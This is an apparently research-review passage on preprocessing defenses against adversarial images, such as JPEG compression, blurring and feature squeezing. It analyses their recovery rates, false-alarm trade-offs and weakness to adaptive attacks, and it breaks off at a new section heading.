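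JPEG, Gaussian blur and random noise did much better than changes in brightness or contrast, which reversed the attack on less than 5% of FGSM and basic iterative method (BIM) images. Against iterative attacks, the destruction rate reached 80 to 90% in the best cases. FGSM images were the hardest to restore. According to Xu and colleagues, even JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly damages a photograph, reversed the attack on at most 30% of them. The destruction rate counts only adversarial images, so it does not measure harm to clean ones.

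Kurakin and colleagues also printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, which blurs and distorts an image in several ways. This undid the attack in 12.5% of FGSM images and 40.4% of BIM images with changes of 16 levels, and in 61.1% and 71.7% with changes of 2 levels. In the 16-level FGSM test, printing and photographing lowered accuracy on the clean images from 85.3% to 79.8%. Each test used only about a hundred images, so small differences could be due to chance, but the process clearly undid attacks with small changes more often than attacks with large ones.

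### Near-complete rescue from minimal attacks

The best results for JPEG come from *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), which compared JPEG at nine quality settings with other filters on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacks on a 50-layer ResNet included the L2 version of CW, as well as FGSM and BIM, which could change each pixel by up to 4 levels.

| Filter | Clean images | CW | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
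|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 58.5% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 53.6% | 49.7% |

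After filtering, accuracy on CW and DeepFool images is always within about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images put through the same filter. The filter in effect removes the attack, and the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the filter's damage to the image. The best filter against these attacks is therefore about the weakest one available. Even JPEG at quality 100, where it rounds as finely as it can, is enough.

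Stronger JPEG compression restores more accuracy against FGSM and BIM. Lowering the quality setting from 90 to 20 raises accuracy against FGSM by almost 11 points but reduces accuracy on clean images by 7 points. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose between accuracy against FGSM and accuracy on clean images, because no single quality setting is best for both.

The paper's abstract says that its methods eliminate up to 98% of such attacks. This figure is the share of lost accuracy that JPEG restored against DeepFool, or 64.6 of the 65.8 percentage points lost. Against FGSM, the best JPEG setting restored 65% of the lost accuracy.

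JPEG compression is also fast. Compressing all 50,000 images at quality 80 took 107 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 2 milliseconds per image. The median filter took at least 14 times as long.

### The blurring result

Blurring has less evidence behind it than JPEG. The "blurring" defense that Qiu and colleagues test on face verifiers probably comes from Li and Li's *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016). Li and Li used a plain average of each 3 by 3 square of pixels rather than a Gaussian blur. On the ±8 checkerboard from the earlier example, plain averaging leaves a ripple of about 0.9 of a grey level, while the 3 by 3 Gaussian leaves 0.07.

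Li and Li's attack searches for a small perturbation that changes an ImageNet classifier's prediction, so it resembles CW more than FGSM. Blurring the adversarial images with an averaging filter raised accuracy on them from almost 0% to 73.0%, while a wider 5 by 5 filter raised it to 68.0%. Li and Li applied the filter only to images that a separate detector had already flagged, so a clean image would be blurred only after a false alarm. Their result therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy on clean images would be lost by blurring every image, as a preprocessing defense would.

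Qiu and colleagues describe feature squeezing, blurring and JPEG compression as proven against CW attacks on ImageNet classifiers. That is a fair summary of this evidence, but only for CW attacks.

### Feature squeezing's filters on their own

Xu and colleagues measured how well each filter works alone before combining them into a detector. Their ImageNet classifier was MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, and they attacked 100 images that it had classified correctly. They ran each version of CW with two target classes, so some cells contain a range.

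| Filter | FGSM | BIM | CW, L-infinity | CW, L2 | CW, L0 | DeepFool | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3–10% | 0% | 11% | 69.7% |
| 4 bits per colour | 5% | 4% | 66–79% | 82–84% | 38–67% | 44% | 68.0% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 22% | 28% | 75–81% | 81–84% | 85% | 72% | 65.4% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 33% | 41% | 73–76% | 77–79% | 79–81% | 66% | 62.1% |
| Non-local smoothing | 10% | 25% | 77–82% | 86–87% | 43–47% | 57% | 65.4% |

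The 2 by 2 median filter scores 85% on some attacked images but 65.4% on clean ones because the attacked images are all ones that MobileNet originally classified correctly, while the clean test includes images it gets wrong even without the filter. With the filter, MobileNet classifies about 94% as many clean images correctly as without it, so 94% is a rough upper limit for accuracy on the attacked images. The filter comes fairly close to that limit against CW but stays far below it against FGSM and BIM.

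Window size involves the same trade-off as JPEG quality. A 3 by 3 median filter restores the correct label for more FGSM and BIM images than a 2 by 2 filter, but it does worse against every CW attack and lowers accuracy on clean images by another 3.3 points.

On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median again worked much better against CW than against BIM or FGSM. Accuracy reached 56% on BIM and 38% on FGSM, and fell from 94.8% to 89.3% on clean images. On MNIST, by contrast, reducing the digits to pure black and white raised accuracy from 54% to 92% on FGSM and from 9% to 87% on BIM, and lowered accuracy on clean digits by only 0.1 of a point. Xu and colleagues did not consider their colour-reduction results on photographs good enough for a standalone defense.

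### Why small attacks are easier to undo

Suppose that on a clean image the correct class leads some wrong class by M points of raw score, and that the perturbation shifts this gap by A points. The wrong class wins when A is greater than M. Now suppose a filter removes a share r of the shift and changes nothing else. The correct class wins again when

$$(1-r)A < M, \quad\text{or}\quad r > 1-\frac{M}{A}$$

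If the correct class leads the wrong class by 10 points on the clean image and an attack shifts the scores by 10.2 points toward the wrong class, a filter has to remove only 2% of that shift to restore the correct label. If the shift is 50 points, the filter has to remove more than 80% of it. Real filters also reduce the original lead, because they erase some of the detail that identifies the object. Stronger filtering therefore helps only while it reduces the attack's shift by more than it reduces the lead.

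CW and DeepFool produce shifts like 10.2 because they look for the smallest change that works. CW's κ setting determines how far the wrong class must lead before the penalty stops. Das and colleagues set κ to 0, which lets the attack stop as soon as the wrong class ties with the correct one, because higher values took too long to compute. The resulting perturbations were less than a twentieth as large in L2 norm as those from FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues adjusted their attacks to produce more confident mistakes, and their filters came less close to restoring full accuracy. The two studies used different networks, but their results differ in the direction the formula predicts.

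FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, FGSM perturbations were about 3 to 4.5 times as large, measured by L2 norm, as those from the L2 version of the CW attack.

BIM's perturbations in the same tests were about as large as those from the L-infinity version of CW, yet the 2 by 2 median filter restored the correct label for 28% of BIM images and at least 75% of the CW ones. The difference may come from the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers, which averaged 99.7% for BIM and 81% to 90% for that version of CW. BIM runs for a set number of steps, so it can keep raising the loss long after the label has changed, whereas FGSM overshoots by making perturbations larger than necessary.

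The classifier's confidence in a wrong label doesn't reliably predict whether an adversarial image will survive preprocessing, though. In their photography experiment, Kurakin and colleagues also tested images that the classifier had got wrong with at least 80% confidence. At 16 levels per pixel, photographing undid 5.1% of these high-confidence FGSM images, compared with 12.5% of randomly chosen ones. For BIM, it undid 60.0% of the high-confidence images but only 40.4% of the random ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence by coordinating pixel changes so finely that photographing destroys the coordination. In the formula's terms, such an attack has a large A, but the filter's r is large too. This may also be why JPEG rescued more BIM images than FGSM images in the tests by Das and colleagues.

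CW keeps its perturbations small, but Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) enlarged them in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They computed a CW perturbation for a 50-layer ResNet and then multiplied it by a constant. They did the equivalent for FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, and reported many of their results for perturbations whose L2 norm averaged 6% of the image's.

One of their defenses, total variance minimisation, discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest, keeping differences between neighbouring pixels small. With this filter, the network classified only 30 to 40% of the attacked images correctly, out of a possible 76%. Das and colleagues tested a related smoothing method on CW images whose perturbations had not been enlarged, and got up to 72.9%. Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of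 it because the methods aren't identical.

Das and colleagues objected to this enlargement because it violates CW's goal of finding a minimal change, but an attacker has no reason to care about that goal as long as nobody notices the result. The enlarged attack is therefore the better test of a defense, and it requires no knowledge of the filter. The near-perfect figures for JPEG depend partly on the attacker stopping at a minimal change.

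### Retraining the network on filtered images

Strong filters reduce accuracy on clean images partly because the network was not trained on filtered images. Retraining it on filtered photographs should recover some of that accuracy, but the defense can then no longer be added to an existing network without changing it.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested a JPEG defense in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, a year before SHIELD. They retrained a small network at nine JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20, which gave them nine networks. Each network classified nine compressed versions of the image, and the system chose the class with the most of the 81 votes. They tested it against FGSM, which changed each pixel by about 5 levels on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on a set of German traffic signs.

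| Dataset | Images | Original network | Nine retrained networks with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs | clean | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs | DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

The system no longer lost accuracy on clean images, and it even did reasonably well against FGSM. SHIELD applies the same idea to ImageNet with less computation. It uses four retrained networks and compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. On the ResNet test described above, its accuracy was 59.3% against FGSM and 65.6% against BIM, better than any single JPEG setting. On clean images it was 72.1%, about the same as JPEG at quality 50. Accuracy against FGSM still fell as the attack grew stronger, from 66.3% for changes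 of 2 levels to 48.6% for changes of 8.

These gains may come partly from the change of networks as well as from compression. The attacker built the adversarial images against the original network, but the defense classifies them by a vote among different networks. An adversarial image is usually less effective against a network other than the one it was made for, with or without a filter.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues helps separate these effects. One of their filters, image quilting, replaces every small patch of the image with a similar one from a collection of a million patches taken from clean photographs, so the result contains no pixels from the attacker. Quilting severely reduces accuracy on clean images unless the network is retrained, which brings accuracy on them to about 70%. The researchers first attacked the original network and tested the resulting images on the retrained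 one, then attacked the retrained network itself. They designed both attacks without accounting for the quilting.

| Attack | Computed against the original network | Computed against the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| BIM | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| CW | 64.1% | 30.5% |

Between 26 and 34 points of quilting's apparent protection depended on the attacker not having the retrained network. JPEG at quality 75 and reduction to 3 bits per colour also improved greatly with retraining, but Guo and colleagues call both weak once the attacker has the retrained network. They found total variance minimisation, quilting, and averaging the classifier's predictions over random crops more robust, and attributed this to the methods' randomness.

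The comparison with adversarial training is the strongest argument for such transformations in this setting. Guo and colleagues tested a publicly released network trained on FGSM images made for more than one network. Its accuracy was 69% against FGSM, the attack used in its training, but only 5% against BIM and 2% against DeepFool. The three transformations, which were not designed for any particular attack, gave at least 33% accuracy against both BIM and DeepFool. However, they lowered accuracy on clean images to between 65% and 70%, while the adversarially trained network, which had a different architecture, reached 80%.

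### How far the results carry over

All of these measurements come from convolutional networks built between about 2013 and 2017. Transformers may need different filter settings, for the reasons given in the previous section, and preprocessing may restore a different amount of their accuracy.

A recent test on a different task found the same trade-off but a much smaller benefit. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks on three detectors of AI-generated images, with perturbation limits from 2 to 8. JPEG at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, and a light blur had a similar effect. Stronger compression or blurring did more harm than good, and the detectors still generally misclassified the altered fakes. Such detectors presumably depend on fine traces that compression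 also removes, so preprocessing would restore less of their accuracy than it does for classifiers of lizards or traffic signs. The results support the older finding that light filtering can weaken an attack, but they can't confirm the older recovery rates for today's object classifiers.

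## Feature squeezing as a detector, and what it misses when false alarms must be rare

A filter can expose an attack without restoring the correct label, as long as it changes the network's prediction. Light filtering rarely changes the prediction for clean photographs but often does for adversarial images, so a large change suggests an attack. Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues built on this difference, caught about 85% of non-adaptive attacks in their tests on photographs while flagging between 5% and 8% of clean images. At a false-alarm rate of 1.28%, it caught only 62%, and the tests were too small to measure its detection rate at 0.1%.

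### How the detector scores an image

A classifier's last step turns its raw class scores into a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The detector runs the network on the image as it arrived and again on one or more filtered copies. (Xu and colleagues call each filter a squeezer.) For each copy, it adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities, ignoring plus and minus signs:

$$\mathrm{score}(x, x_{sq}) = \|g(x) - g(x_{sq})\|_1$$

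Here g(x) is the list for the original image and g(x_sq) is the list for the squeezed copy. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and reaches its maximum of 2 if the network assigns a probability of 1 to one class before squeezing and to a different class afterwards.

The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes when the image is squeezed. Suppose the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and gives the squeezed copy 40% and 60%. Fifty percentage points have moved from cat to dog, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

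Squeezers differ in which attacks they undo, and a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. The detector therefore uses several squeezers and keeps the largest score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that, on a clean image, the largest score comes from whichever squeezer does the most damage.

The detector flags the image if this largest score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues scored a sample of clean images and chose a value that at most 5% of the scores exceeded. This step uses no adversarial images, so it doesn't require guessing the attack.

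Xu, Evans and Qi had a good reason to fix the false-alarm rate first. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), they had chosen the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. With a single 2 by 2 median filter on CIFAR-10, the detector was 87.5% accurate. It caught 95.27% of the attacks but also flagged 20.27% of the clean images. In the later paper, they point out that most images in real use are benign, so a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks, however accurate it looked on a balanced test.

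### Results near the 5% setting

For the main tests, Xu and colleagues made 100 adversarial images with each attack, then added as many clean images as there were adversarial ones in total. They used a random half of the images to set the thresholds and the other half to measure the results. They tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the best one for each dataset, which probably inflates the figures a little.

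| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2 by 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2 by 2 median, non-local smoothing | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2 by 2 median, non-local smoothing | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

An attack counts as successful here if it achieved its goal against the unprotected network. Rates vary widely between attacks, which the overall rates do not show. The table below includes the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA), a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Ranges in the table cover two choices of target class.

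| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW, L-infinity | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| CW, L2 | 100% | 100% | 92–100% |
| CW, L0 | 91–94% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| JSMA | 100% | 84–88% | not tested |

The detector missed almost four out of five FGSM images on CIFAR-10, even though FGSM is the oldest and crudest attack in the table. This surprised Xu and colleagues, who suspected that the perturbations were too large for their squeezers. The detector is weakest against attacks that its squeezers fail to undo, because the network then gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing, and the score stays low.

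A squeezer that restores the right label may still not trigger the alarm. On CIFAR-10, a score above 1.14 requires more than 57 percentage points of probability to move between classes. If the network was 60% sure of the wrong class and squeezing makes it 60% sure of the right one, as few as 20 points may have moved.

The overall detection rate of 84.53% also depends on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven sets of adversarial CIFAR-10 images came from versions of CW, which the detector almost never misses. If FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW and JSMA had equal weight, the average would be about 68%.

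### Why a stricter threshold loses so many attacks

The paper's only results at false-alarm rates well below 5% come from a comparison with MagNet, a detector that uses an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce clean images) instead of fixed filters. Xu and colleagues ran MagNet on their own networks and images, then adjusted feature squeezing's thresholds to match MagNet's false-alarm rate.

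| Dataset | False-alarm rate | Feature squeezing detects | MagNet detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet did much better than feature squeezing on digits and worse on photographs, but the more important comparison is between feature squeezing at this stricter setting and at its usual one. The tests were small enough that the published percentages can be matched to whole numbers of images. On CIFAR-10, they fit 27 false alarms among 548 clean images at the usual setting and 7 at the stricter one, while the number of attacks detected falls from 459 to 336 out of 543. The stricter setting therefore raises 20 fewer false alarms but misses 123 more attacks. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 18 fewer false alarms and 84 more missed attacks, an increase from 8 misses to 92.

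Squeezing also changes the network's predictions on some clean images. The 2 by 2 median filter lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images by about 5.5 points, so at least that share of them must go from a right label to a wrong one, which already exceeds the 5% allowed for false alarms. To stay within that limit, the detection threshold has to be high enough to let some images pass even though squeezing changes their label. For this filter alone, the threshold is 1.13.

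Stronger squeezers push the threshold even higher. On CIFAR-10, a 3 by 3 median filter needs a threshold of 1.94 and detects 48.6% of attacks. Reducing the photographs to 1 bit per colour needs 1.9997, almost the maximum possible score, and detects 1.3%. On MNIST, however, 1-bit rounding barely affects a clean digit, so a threshold of 0.0005 was enough to keep false alarms below 5%.

A detection threshold that starts at 1.14 out of a maximum of 2 can't rise much further. To prevent more false alarms, the threshold must exceed the scores of the clean images that squeezing damaged most, and the detector then misses every attack with a moderate score. It catches only attacks where squeezing moves the network from near certainty in one class to near certainty in another.

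Some networks rarely produce such extreme scores. MobileNet, the ImageNet classifier, averages only about 75% confidence on clean images. If squeezing moves it from 75% confidence in the wrong class to 75% in the right one and nothing else changes, the score is 1.5. The ImageNet threshold was already 1.21 at the looser setting.

The 2017 note gives some support to this explanation. Its CIFAR-10 network got only 78.3% of clean images right, and Xu and colleagues blamed the high false-alarm rate on the network's unstable predictions for clean images. Feature squeezing therefore probably works best on accurate, confident networks, and worst on difficult tasks where many clean images are close to a boundary between classes.

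### A million images and a hundred attacks

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a website receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and the detector performs as it did on CIFAR-10.

| False-alarm rate | Clean images flagged | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Real attacks among all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | about 85 | about 15 | 1 in 590 |
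| 1.28% | about 12,800 | about 62 | about 38 | 1 in 210 |

In general, if a share π of images are adversarial, the detector catches a share d of them and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Catching all 100 attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the share of real attacks among alarms only from 1 in 590 to 1 in 500. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, even with perfect detection.

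The burden of false alarms also depends on what happens to flagged images. Running a slower automatic check on 50,000 extra images may be practical, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 139 hours.

Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker probing an online service may submit many failed attempts before finding an image that works, and that the detector flags some of these failures too. It flagged 20% of them on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet, well above the rates for clean images. Even with frequent false alarms, an operator could therefore use the detector to watch accounts instead of single images. If alarms are independent across images, an account that submits 20 clean images has about a 1.6% chance of setting off four or more at a 5% false-alarm rate, while an account that submits 20 failed attacks has about a 68% chance at a 22% detection rate.

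Assuming that false alarms are independent is optimistic, since a user with unusual photographs will probably trigger the detector repeatedly. The 22% is also uncertain, because the published percentages imply it represents two images out of nine. Still, this use of the detector seems more promising than acting on each alarm separately.

### How many clean images a test needs

With 548 clean images, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to about half an image. A detector with that true rate would have a 58% chance of flagging none of them, but one with a true rate of 0.5% would still have about a 6% chance. Zero false alarms would therefore rule out only true rates above roughly 0.55%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

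If a detector flags none of n clean images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires at least 3,000 clean images with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% requires 30,000.

The low false-positive rates in the MagNet comparison are uncertain because they come from small samples. Seven false alarms out of 548 images are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The MNIST rate of 0.40% represents two false alarms on about 500 images, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 1.4%. Xu and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds to produce these rates, apparently using the same images they reported them on, so the rates on new images could easily be higher.

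On ImageNet, they set the threshold to flag no more than 5% of the clean images in one half of the data, but it flagged 8.33% of those in the other half. With roughly 450 clean images in each half, a difference of one or two percentage points would be ordinary, but chance alone would not usually produce a difference of more than three.

Xu and colleagues could have avoided these limits by testing more clean images. They used so few because they wanted equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and the adversarial ones were slow to generate. The L0 version of CW took between 10 and 16 minutes for each ImageNet image. But clean images need only a few runs of the network, and neither setting the threshold nor measuring the false-alarm rate requires equal numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would have produced around 50 false alarms, enough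 for a reasonable estimate.

Small samples are still common. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The detector checks for internal features that adversarial images tend to activate, and its threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 2%. The researchers set that threshold on 100 clean images and tested it on another 100. If two of 100 calibration images exceed a threshold, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 7%.

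The same experiments point to a problem that larger samples wouldn't solve. One of the simpler comparison methods had almost perfect precision (the share of alarms that are real) when all the images came from the same dataset, but its precision fell to around 70% when the researchers moved between ordinary photographs and medical images. That is about three false alarms for every seven real ones in a test where half the images were adversarial, and the ratio would be far worse if attacks were rare. Feature squeezing could have a similar problem when users send different pictures from those in the calibration set, because its threshold also depends on how the network responds to a particular collection of clean images.

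### A high area under the curve

Many papers summarise a detector's performance with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks detected against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. They used AUC because it avoids choosing a threshold, but noted that it isn't ideal when one kind of image is much rarer than the other.

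Feature squeezing has an AUC of 0.994 on MNIST, 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.942 on ImageNet. The AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so even AUCs this high don't guarantee good detection there.

Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. One hypothetical detector catches 90% of attacks without any false alarms but can't tell the other 10% from clean images. Another catches nothing until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%, and from then on it catches everything. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of attacks and the second catches none.

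Feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 falls between these extremes, with an AUC of 0.957 and a detection rate of 61.88% at 1.28% false alarms. On MNIST, the AUC is almost perfect, but the miss rate is 21% at 0.40% false alarms. A detector with a high AUC can therefore still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates a busy service would need. A low AUC is more informative, because a detector that can't separate adversarial from legitimate images overall is unlikely to be useful at most thresholds.

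### Later tests of the detector

Some of the later results for feature squeezing are very low indeed. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, compared it with their own detector and several others. They drew 1,000 clean images and 1,000 adversarial ones for each attack, and repeated the sampling ten times. Two CIFAR-10 networks, a VGG and a ResNet, gave these AUCs for feature squeezing:

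| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, up to 8 levels per pixel | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| BIM, up to 8 levels | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| PGD, up to 8 levels | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Auto-PGD, up to about 38 levels | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| CW | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Average over all attacks and strengths | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that depends less on the attacker's choice of step size. An AUC of 0.13 means that a clean image usually gets a higher score than an adversarial one, so the detector tends to flag clean images instead of adversarial ones. Flagging low scores instead would catch these attacks more often but miss most CW images on the ResNet.

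Bhusal and colleagues offer an explanation based on adding random noise to images, and it probably applies to squeezing too. On photographs, a strong iterative attack can push an image so far into the wrong class's region that a small disturbance hardly changes the network's output. Clean images are often closer to a boundary, so their outputs change more. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, BIM changed each pixel by at most about 2 levels, so this reversal was less likely to appear. An attacker can exploit it without knowing anything about the detector, provided larger perturbations are allowed.

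*PASA* is a competing method, and feature squeezing might have done better with settings tuned to these networks. But its weakness against attacks that overshoot appears elsewhere too. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which proposes a detector based on planted weaknesses, tested Xu and colleagues' implementation of feature squeezing and found that it detected CW well but did poorly against FGSM and PGD, with a detection rate of 33% in the worst case.

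The good results for CW don't hold in every test either. *KoALA* (2025) limited all its attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet to changing each pixel by at most 2 levels, and reports that feature squeezing had low detection rates for both FGSM and CW. These rates count only images whose clean version the detector had accepted, so a detector that flagged half of all clean images could still score well on the rest. The detection rate therefore has to be read together with a separate figure for performance on clean images.

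Few later comparisons show how well feature squeezing works when false alarms must be rare. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that re-ran several detectors, set feature squeezing to a 5% false-positive rate, but used half of the test data to do so. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), a benchmark for attacks on text, allowed 10% and said the standard should become stricter as the field develops. Bhusal and colleagues set thresholds for their own detector at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but their main comparison with feature squeezing uses AUC.

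*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes feature squeezing as having "minimal false positives", without giving a rate. At the setting behind its best-known results, feature squeezing wrongly flags one clean image in 20, or one in 12 on ImageNet. The MagNet comparison is better evidence about stricter false-positive limits, despite its small sample.

### What a reliable detector would imply

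Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to undoing it than one might expect, at least when computing time doesn't matter.

His result covers every perturbation up to some size ε, not just known attacks. A detector handles an image robustly if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and either correctly labels or flags every altered version within distance ε. A false alarm on the clean image counts as a failure, because otherwise a detector could succeed by flagging everything.

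Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never raises an alarm and resists perturbations up to ε/2. Suppose the classifier receives an image that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2:

1. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the one it received until it finds one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label.

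The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the received image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the received image, so it is within ε of the original. The detector rejects every mislabeled image within that distance, so the classifier's label for the image found is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

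The search makes this classifier far too slow to run in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, though he accepts that this isn't settled. If he is right, a claim to detect attacks of size ε deserves the same suspicion as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size ε/2.

This gives a way to check claims about low error rates. Tramèr estimates the share of images that a detector handles robustly as at least

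$$1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's ordinary error rate})$$

Suppose someone claimed a CIFAR-10 detector with 0.1% false alarms and 1% misses against any perturbation of up to 8 levels per pixel, on a classifier with a 5% error rate. The formula gives about 94% accuracy under attacks of up to 4 levels. In 2021, the best classifier trained without additional data reached about 79% under such attacks. The detector would therefore imply a large advance in classification, which its inventors had probably not noticed.

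Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 30%. Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. The best guaranteed detector he found handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images under perturbations of up to 8 levels, and the best guaranteed classifier handled 39% under perturbations of up to 4. He had to leave out detectors reported only with an AUC, because an AUC doesn't give a usable pair of error rates.

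Feature squeezing is among the 14, with an implied accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet, against 54% for the best robust classifier. That 67% is hard to reproduce from the original paper, where MobileNet's accuracy is 68.36%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 8.33% and the overall miss rate of 14.06% leaves about 46%. Tramèr may have used the top-5 accuracy of 88.25%, which only requires the right class to be among the network's five best guesses. With the ordinary accuracy, the feature squeezing result isn't suspiciously good, so his argument is weaker against this detector than against most of the others.

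The calculation also treats results against a fixed set of attacks as worst-case results, whereas Xu and colleagues presented their main detection rates as results against attackers who don't adapt. Tramèr thinks so many detectors look implausibly good mainly because their inventors showed that the detectors could catch certain known attacks, then concluded that they could catch all attacks.

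## Attacks designed with the preprocessing in mind

An attacker who accounts for the preprocessing removes most of the protection it gives against non-adaptive attacks. In one ImageNet test, a classifier using JPEG compression at quality 50 had 30% accuracy under an attack that ignored the compression, but 0.6% under an attack with the same pixel limit that took it into account.

### The filter is part of the target

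A defended system with filter g and classifier f computes f(g(x)) for an image x. The attacker needs a small change to x that makes this output wrong, whatever the classifier does with the unfiltered image. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song attacked an ImageNet classifier through JPEG compression at quality 25, changing each pixel value by at most one level. The attack lowered accuracy from 60% to 13% with compression. Without compression, the same altered images lowered it only from 71% to 62%. In their survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) accordingly count any preprocessing as part of the system under attack.

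Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, says that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A fixed filter has no key, so its security should not depend on keeping any part of it secret. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) applies the principle to a defense that earlier researchers had tested only against attacks that did not account for it. The paper calls the assumption that attackers will ignore the defense unrealistic, because the designs of standard compression methods are public. An attacker who knows that a system uses JPEG, but not at which quality, has only about a hundred settings to consider.

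### Searching through a rounding step

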